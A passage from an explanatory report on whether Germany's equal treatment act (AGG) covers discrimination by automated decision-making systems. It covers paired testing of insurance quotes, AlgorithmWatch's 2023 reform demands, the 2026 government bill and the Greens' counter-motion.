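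These figures show that comparing quotes with an acquaintance can be misleading. If the sender is 70 and in class 8, and her friend is 50 and in class 21, their average quotes would be about €280 apart. But a 50-year-old in class 8 would pay €94 more than the friend, so that part of the gap is not due to age. A comparison can also hide an age difference. A 70-year-old in class 21 who compared her quote with that of a 50-year-old in class 1 would find that she pays €127 less and have no reason to report anything, although she pays €117 more than a 50-year-old with the same record.

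According to Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, drivers aged 63 to 67 pay the lowest average premiums of any age group despite the surcharges, a finding that defenders of age-based pricing like to cite. Many drivers in this group have driven for decades without an accident, and the discount they earn can exceed the surcharge for age, which may explain the low average.

The sender could therefore run a better test without her friend. She could request a quote with her own details, request another with only her age changed, then enter her real age again to check that the first price comes back. This is a small paired test, and it respects AlgorithmWatch's request that people not pass on other people's data. One of the two older drivers whom Pape and colleagues interviewed had done almost the same thing by accident. He was thinking of transferring his car insurance to his 43-year-old son,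 entered the same details with only the age changed, and found that his son would pay nearly €300 a year less.

Even this careful test changed occupation along with age. The researchers entered "employee" for the younger drivers and "pensioner" for the oldest group, so occupation could explain part of the gap they found. A few more requests for employed 70-year-olds would have settled this. Their averages also cover many insurers and can't be used to prove what any one company does, so the sender would have to repeat her test with her own insurer, ideally for several cars and no-claims classes.

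If the difference held up, she would have shown unequal treatment by age, which the AGG still allows if the insurer's risk calculation supports it. BaFin can check that calculation, but the customer generally can't, because insurers treat the underlying data as a trade secret.

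## The campaign to extend the equal treatment law to algorithms

AlgorithmWatch wants lawmakers to amend the AGG so that people such as the driver with the two quotes can learn more about a decision and challenge it more easily. In a policy brief of February 2022, it argued that those responsible for discrimination by ADM systems rarely face consequences. It set out detailed demands on 17 January 2023 in *Algorithmenbasierte Diskriminierung anerkennen und Schutzlücken im AGG schließen* (2023), an open letter to the federal government on behalf of 21 organizations.

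That government left office in 2025 without reforming the act. The campaign continued, at least formally. AlgorithmWatch's lobby register entry, *Novellierung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes (AGG)* (2024), names algorithmic discrimination as the gap to close and was still current on 1 July 2026. Bündnis F5, an alliance of digital-rights groups that includes AlgorithmWatch, registered the same aim in *Reform des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetz* (2024). AlgorithmWatch does not seem to have published a statement on the 2026 reform bill, so the letter remains its fullest account of what it wants.

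### Which decisions and which groups the act covers

In the letter, AlgorithmWatch first asks that the AGG cover partly and fully automated decisions. It cites the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the government, which concluded in 2019 that the act does not cover some situations in which algorithmic results cause or encourage discrimination. The commission suggested extending the act to all automated decisions or, more narrowly, to sensitive areas such as health care.

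The current government shares the concern but doubts that this gap exists. When the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, raised the subject in June 2026, the federal government replied that the act is technology-neutral and so already applies to AI systems (Bundesregierung, 2026). Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh reached the same conclusion in their 2023 legal opinion.

For employers and shops, then, a new clause would mostly restate the law. The gaps are in who has to obey it. The letter cites the case of the Dutch authorities, who relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly told thousands of families to repay benefits for their children. A German welfare office that did the same would mostly fall outside the AGG, whatever software it used, because it is a public authority. It is less clear whether the law covers online platforms. In the policy brief, AlgorithmWatch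 pointed out that Facebook decided who saw the truck driver ad, but that applicants can take legal action over a discriminatory job ad only against the employer.

AlgorithmWatch also wants an open list of protected characteristics, so that courts could recognize grounds the act does not name. A learning system may disadvantage a group defined only by a combination of seemingly neutral facts, such as the female dog owners over 40 in AlgorithmWatch's example. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organization that works mainly through lawsuits, makes the same demand in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026). It notes that the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already have open lists.

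The comparison is weaker than it looks because those two texts mainly bind states, which have to treat everyone equally anyway, while a private company may generally choose its customers and set its prices. Under an open list, a shop could not know in advance whether a court would object to, for example, a surcharge for people who order at night. Even *Gleiche Rechte für alle* (Tesfaiesus, Slawik and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the Green group in the Bundestag that takes up most of the letter's demands, only asks the government to examine an open list. Adding named grounds would create less uncertainty. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte suggests nationality, social status and chronic illness, among others. These additions would help people whom a program marks down for being poor, but they would not help the dog owners.

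Proxy variables are a poor reason for an open list of protected characteristics. AlgorithmWatch doubts that the ban on indirect discrimination always covers them, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte gives the example of a program that uses the year a person left school instead of age. But such a program disadvantages older people, whom the act already protects. AlgorithmWatch's better objection is that companies can justify indirect discrimination more easily than direct discrimination. Using a proxy would help a company much less if the courts followed Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh and required a causal connection instead of a mere correlation.

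The letter also calls for an explicit ban on intersectional discrimination, in which protected characteristics combine to have an effect that none of them has alone. AlgorithmWatch cites tests in which face recognition performed about as well on white women and Black men as on white men, but clearly worse on Black women. Section 4 of the AGG already covers unequal treatment on several grounds, but it only requires a company to justify each ground.

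In an invented example, a shop refuses credit to 30% of women aged 35 to 45 and 10% of its other customers. If these women make up 15% of its female customers, the shop refuses 13% of all women and 10% of men, a gap that a judge might put down to chance. If they make up half of all customers aged 35 to 45, it refuses 20% of that age group. Comparing customers only by sex or only by age therefore does not reveal the 30% refusal rate. A clause telling courts to compare the combined group would help claimants without imposing a new duty on companies that do not discriminate.

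### Who can act when nobody knows she is a victim

Under the AGG, nobody can sue on behalf of the women who never saw the truck driver ad. AlgorithmWatch therefore proposes a rule for discrimination with no individually identifiable victims. EU law already recognizes such cases. In 2008 the Court of Justice held (C-54/07) that a Belgian employer discriminated by announcing that he would not hire people of a certain origin, although no rejected applicant had come forward. Possible sanctions under the proposed rule include a fine, an order to adapt the system and a temporary or permanent ban on its use. No German authority can impose such sanctions under the AGG, and AlgorithmWatch does not say in the letter which one should.

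Associations could fill part of this gap if they had the right to sue. AlgorithmWatch wants qualified associations to be able to bring collective actions in the general interest, without an individual claimant. It also wants to let associations and counseling offices assert a victim's claim in their own name, which would spare the victim the financial risk and much of the strain. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte points out that German environmental and consumer law already allow collective actions, as does Berlin's state anti-discrimination act.

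This demand best fits the way ADM systems work, because one judgment against a rule could help everyone it affects. An association could also pay for the kind of large paired test that the woman in Hesse could not afford. The policy brief cites the American Civil Liberties Union's lawsuit against Facebook as a precedent. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook promised to change its advertising platforms. According to AlgorithmWatch, later studies found signs that Facebook's advertising still discriminated, so an association would have to keep checking after it won.

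### What companies would have to disclose

An association with the right to sue would still have to find the faulty rule. AlgorithmWatch wants regular impact assessments and independent, standardized audits of automated decision-making systems, with results published where possible. It also wants counseling offices to have a right to learn who uses a system, for what purpose, how its model works and what risks it carries, and the people affected to have a right to an explanation. Nina Bewig of Berlin's state office for equal treatment, quoted in its policy brief, goes further and wants companies to disclose code and technical documentation.

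Few counselors could make much use of code. Knowing which facts counted against a client would help them more, and since the recent GDPR judgments the client can often get that information herself. The office still has no right to this information, and the client's right is less certain if a person made the final decision.

Audits are probably the most expensive demand, and they would overlap with EU law. From December 2027, the AI Act will require developers of credit-scoring and hiring systems to check their training data for bias. A German audit requirement would also cover systems outside the Act's high-risk rules, such as car insurance pricing or a form that offers only two gender options. But AlgorithmWatch's letter sets no lower limit, so a small shop might need an independent audit of its order form. Tesfaiesus and colleagues would restrict the requirement to systems that make individual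 decisions or largely prepare them. That would exempt most order forms, though perhaps not one that rejects two-letter surnames.

The German government concedes that claimants usually don't know how a system works and so can't fully meet their burden of proof, but it thinks courts can deal with this problem. When only one side knows the relevant facts, German courts can require that side to set them out. The government wants to see how judges apply this principle to automated decision-making (ADM) systems before it changes § 22, the AGG's rule on proof.

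Judges can develop the principle only if cases reach them, and people rarely sue over discrimination that is hidden from them. A claimant also needs enough evidence of worse treatment before a court will question the company. The Greens propose extending § 22 to the unequal treatment itself, which a claimant must now prove in full, and stating in the act that tests and statistics can be sufficient evidence. This would make paired testing much more useful in court and would add no paperwork for companies that are not sued.

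The government also points to Article 22 of the GDPR. But that article may not help a rejected tenant if the landlord looked at a program's recommendation and then made the decision himself, and it does not establish whether a decision was discriminatory.

### What the 2026 bill would change

The German government's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026) responds mainly to pressure from the EU. Germany had until 19 June 2026 to implement two directives on equality bodies, and the European Commission has been pursuing the country since 2015 over inadequate protection against gender discrimination in goods and services. The responsible ministries circulated a draft on 13 April and gave associations four days to comment. The bill went to the Bundesrat on 7 May, and the Bundestag held its first reading in June. None of the bill's articles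 mentions algorithms or software.

Even so, the bill would help people who suspect an ADM system of discriminating against them by extending the time for making a claim from two months to four, which AlgorithmWatch did not ask for in the letter. At present, the claim may be due before the company has to answer a GDPR request. With four months, someone who sends a request within the first few weeks could read the answer before deciding whether to make a claim.

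The extra time does little for people who do not suspect discrimination. According to the bill's explanatory notes, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, the reason for the extension is that victims often have to come to terms with the experience and shy away from a public dispute. That reason applies to victims who know what happened, and the bill does not change when the period begins for a rejected applicant. Sozialverband VdK, a welfare association that welcomes the bill, considers four months too short. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte wants three years, or at least 12 months. The Greens want 12 months from the day the person learns of the discrimination.

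The bill also sets up a free conciliation body at the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. A conciliator with the qualifications of a judge would try to broker an agreement and, if that failed, give a non-binding opinion on the facts and the law. Unlike most ordinary complaints, an application to the body would meet the AGG deadline if the body forwarded it to the company in time.

The conciliator could ask the company for documents that might show how a system reached its result. The Bundesrat objected that the conciliator cannot enforce such a request, so the conciliation would probably fail if a company refused. The Bundesregierung kept the provision unchanged and plans to settle details of the procedure in a later regulation. It expects about 480 applications a year for all kinds of discrimination, few of which are likely to concern ADM systems.

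The agency could speak at a court hearing in support of a claimant, if she agrees. It could also comment on fundamental legal questions at the court's request, unless it is already supporting the claimant in that case. The EU directives require equality bodies to have at least one of three powers: to support a claimant, to sue on her behalf or to sue in their own name in the public interest. The government chose the first, which is the least like the lawsuits AlgorithmWatch wants associations to be able to bring.

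The bill removes the limit to mass transactions only for gender discrimination. The ban would then cover all contracts for publicly available goods and services that a provider concludes without regard to the person. A landlord with 20 apartments could generally no longer use a program to filter out women, but could still filter by age. A shop that calculates an individual price for each customer could no longer defend itself against a claim of gender discrimination by arguing that its terms are not comparable. It might still argue that a price based on a personal profile does have regard to the person, and the bill does not settle that question. If the credit check in Hesse marked the customer down for being a woman of around 40, the wider ban would cover her gender but not her age.

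The bill also covers one proxy for gender, although its drafters were not thinking of software. Treating someone worse because of pregnancy or motherhood would count as direct gender discrimination throughout the act, not only at work. If a shop's program inferred from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant and refused her credit for that reason, the shop could not rely on the looser test for indirect discrimination.

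Measured against the letter of 2023, the bill meets no demand in full and two in part:

| Demand in the letter | Government bill | Greens' motion |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit coverage of automated decisions | No | Yes |
| Open list of characteristics | No | Asks the government to examine it |
| Sanctions without an identifiable victim | No | Partly, through collective actions |
| Intersectional discrimination | No | Only in the explanation |
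| Collective actions | No | Yes, for associations and the agency |
| Suits on a victim's behalf | Partly: the agency can support her at the hearing | No |
| Audits and impact assessments | No | Yes |
| Rights to information | Partly: a conciliator can ask for documents | Yes |

### The dispute in parliament

The Greens tabled their motion (21/6337) on 9 June 2026. Several of its 28 points go beyond the letter. Tesfaiesus and colleagues want the AGG to bind public authorities and to make platform operators share responsibility for ensuring that systems don't discriminate. Insurers would have to explain the basis of their calculations on request. The motion would also designate the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency as an authority under Article 77 of the AI Act, so that it could request documentation on high-risk systems.

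The Greens' proposal to name algorithmic systems in the definition of indirect discrimination could backfire. A company whose program openly deducted points for age might then argue that anything a program does is indirect discrimination, which is easier to justify. The Bundesrat's request has a similar problem. The Bundesrat notes that § 3 does not define algorithmic discrimination and cites the 2023 legal opinion to show that the act covers the problem inadequately, but Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh advise against a separate category for algorithmic cases. A sentence stating that both direct and indirect discrimination can occur through an ADM system would avoid both problems.

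Experts at the committee hearing on 5 October disagreed about the bill, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Expertenstreit um die Novelle zum Antidiskriminierungsgesetz* (2026). Outside parliament, many critics accept the bill's provisions but object to what it leaves out. The women lawyers' association djb (2026) sees improvements but calls the bill largely a minimal implementation of EU rules. Von Stosch finds that it only partly achieves its aims. The SPD-Fraktion (2026), the parliamentary group of the Social Democrats, one of the governing parties, said in June that it wanted to turn the many small steps so far into a major reform.

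In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticized the bill on 11 November, when it was still a draft, for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. They describe a delivery service that locked a Black driver out of his work account because a biometric identity check did not recognize him. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte had written in April that the AGG currently offers no way to act against discrimination by ADM systems. This is an overstatement, because an employed driver in Germany could already claim indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. The bill would give him two more months to make the claim, and free conciliation. It would not require the company to disclose how often the check fails for Black drivers, and associations could not sue on behalf of other drivers locked out by the check.

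The Bundesregierung has promised only to keep examining whether further rules are necessary, and whether anti-discrimination law is the right place for them.
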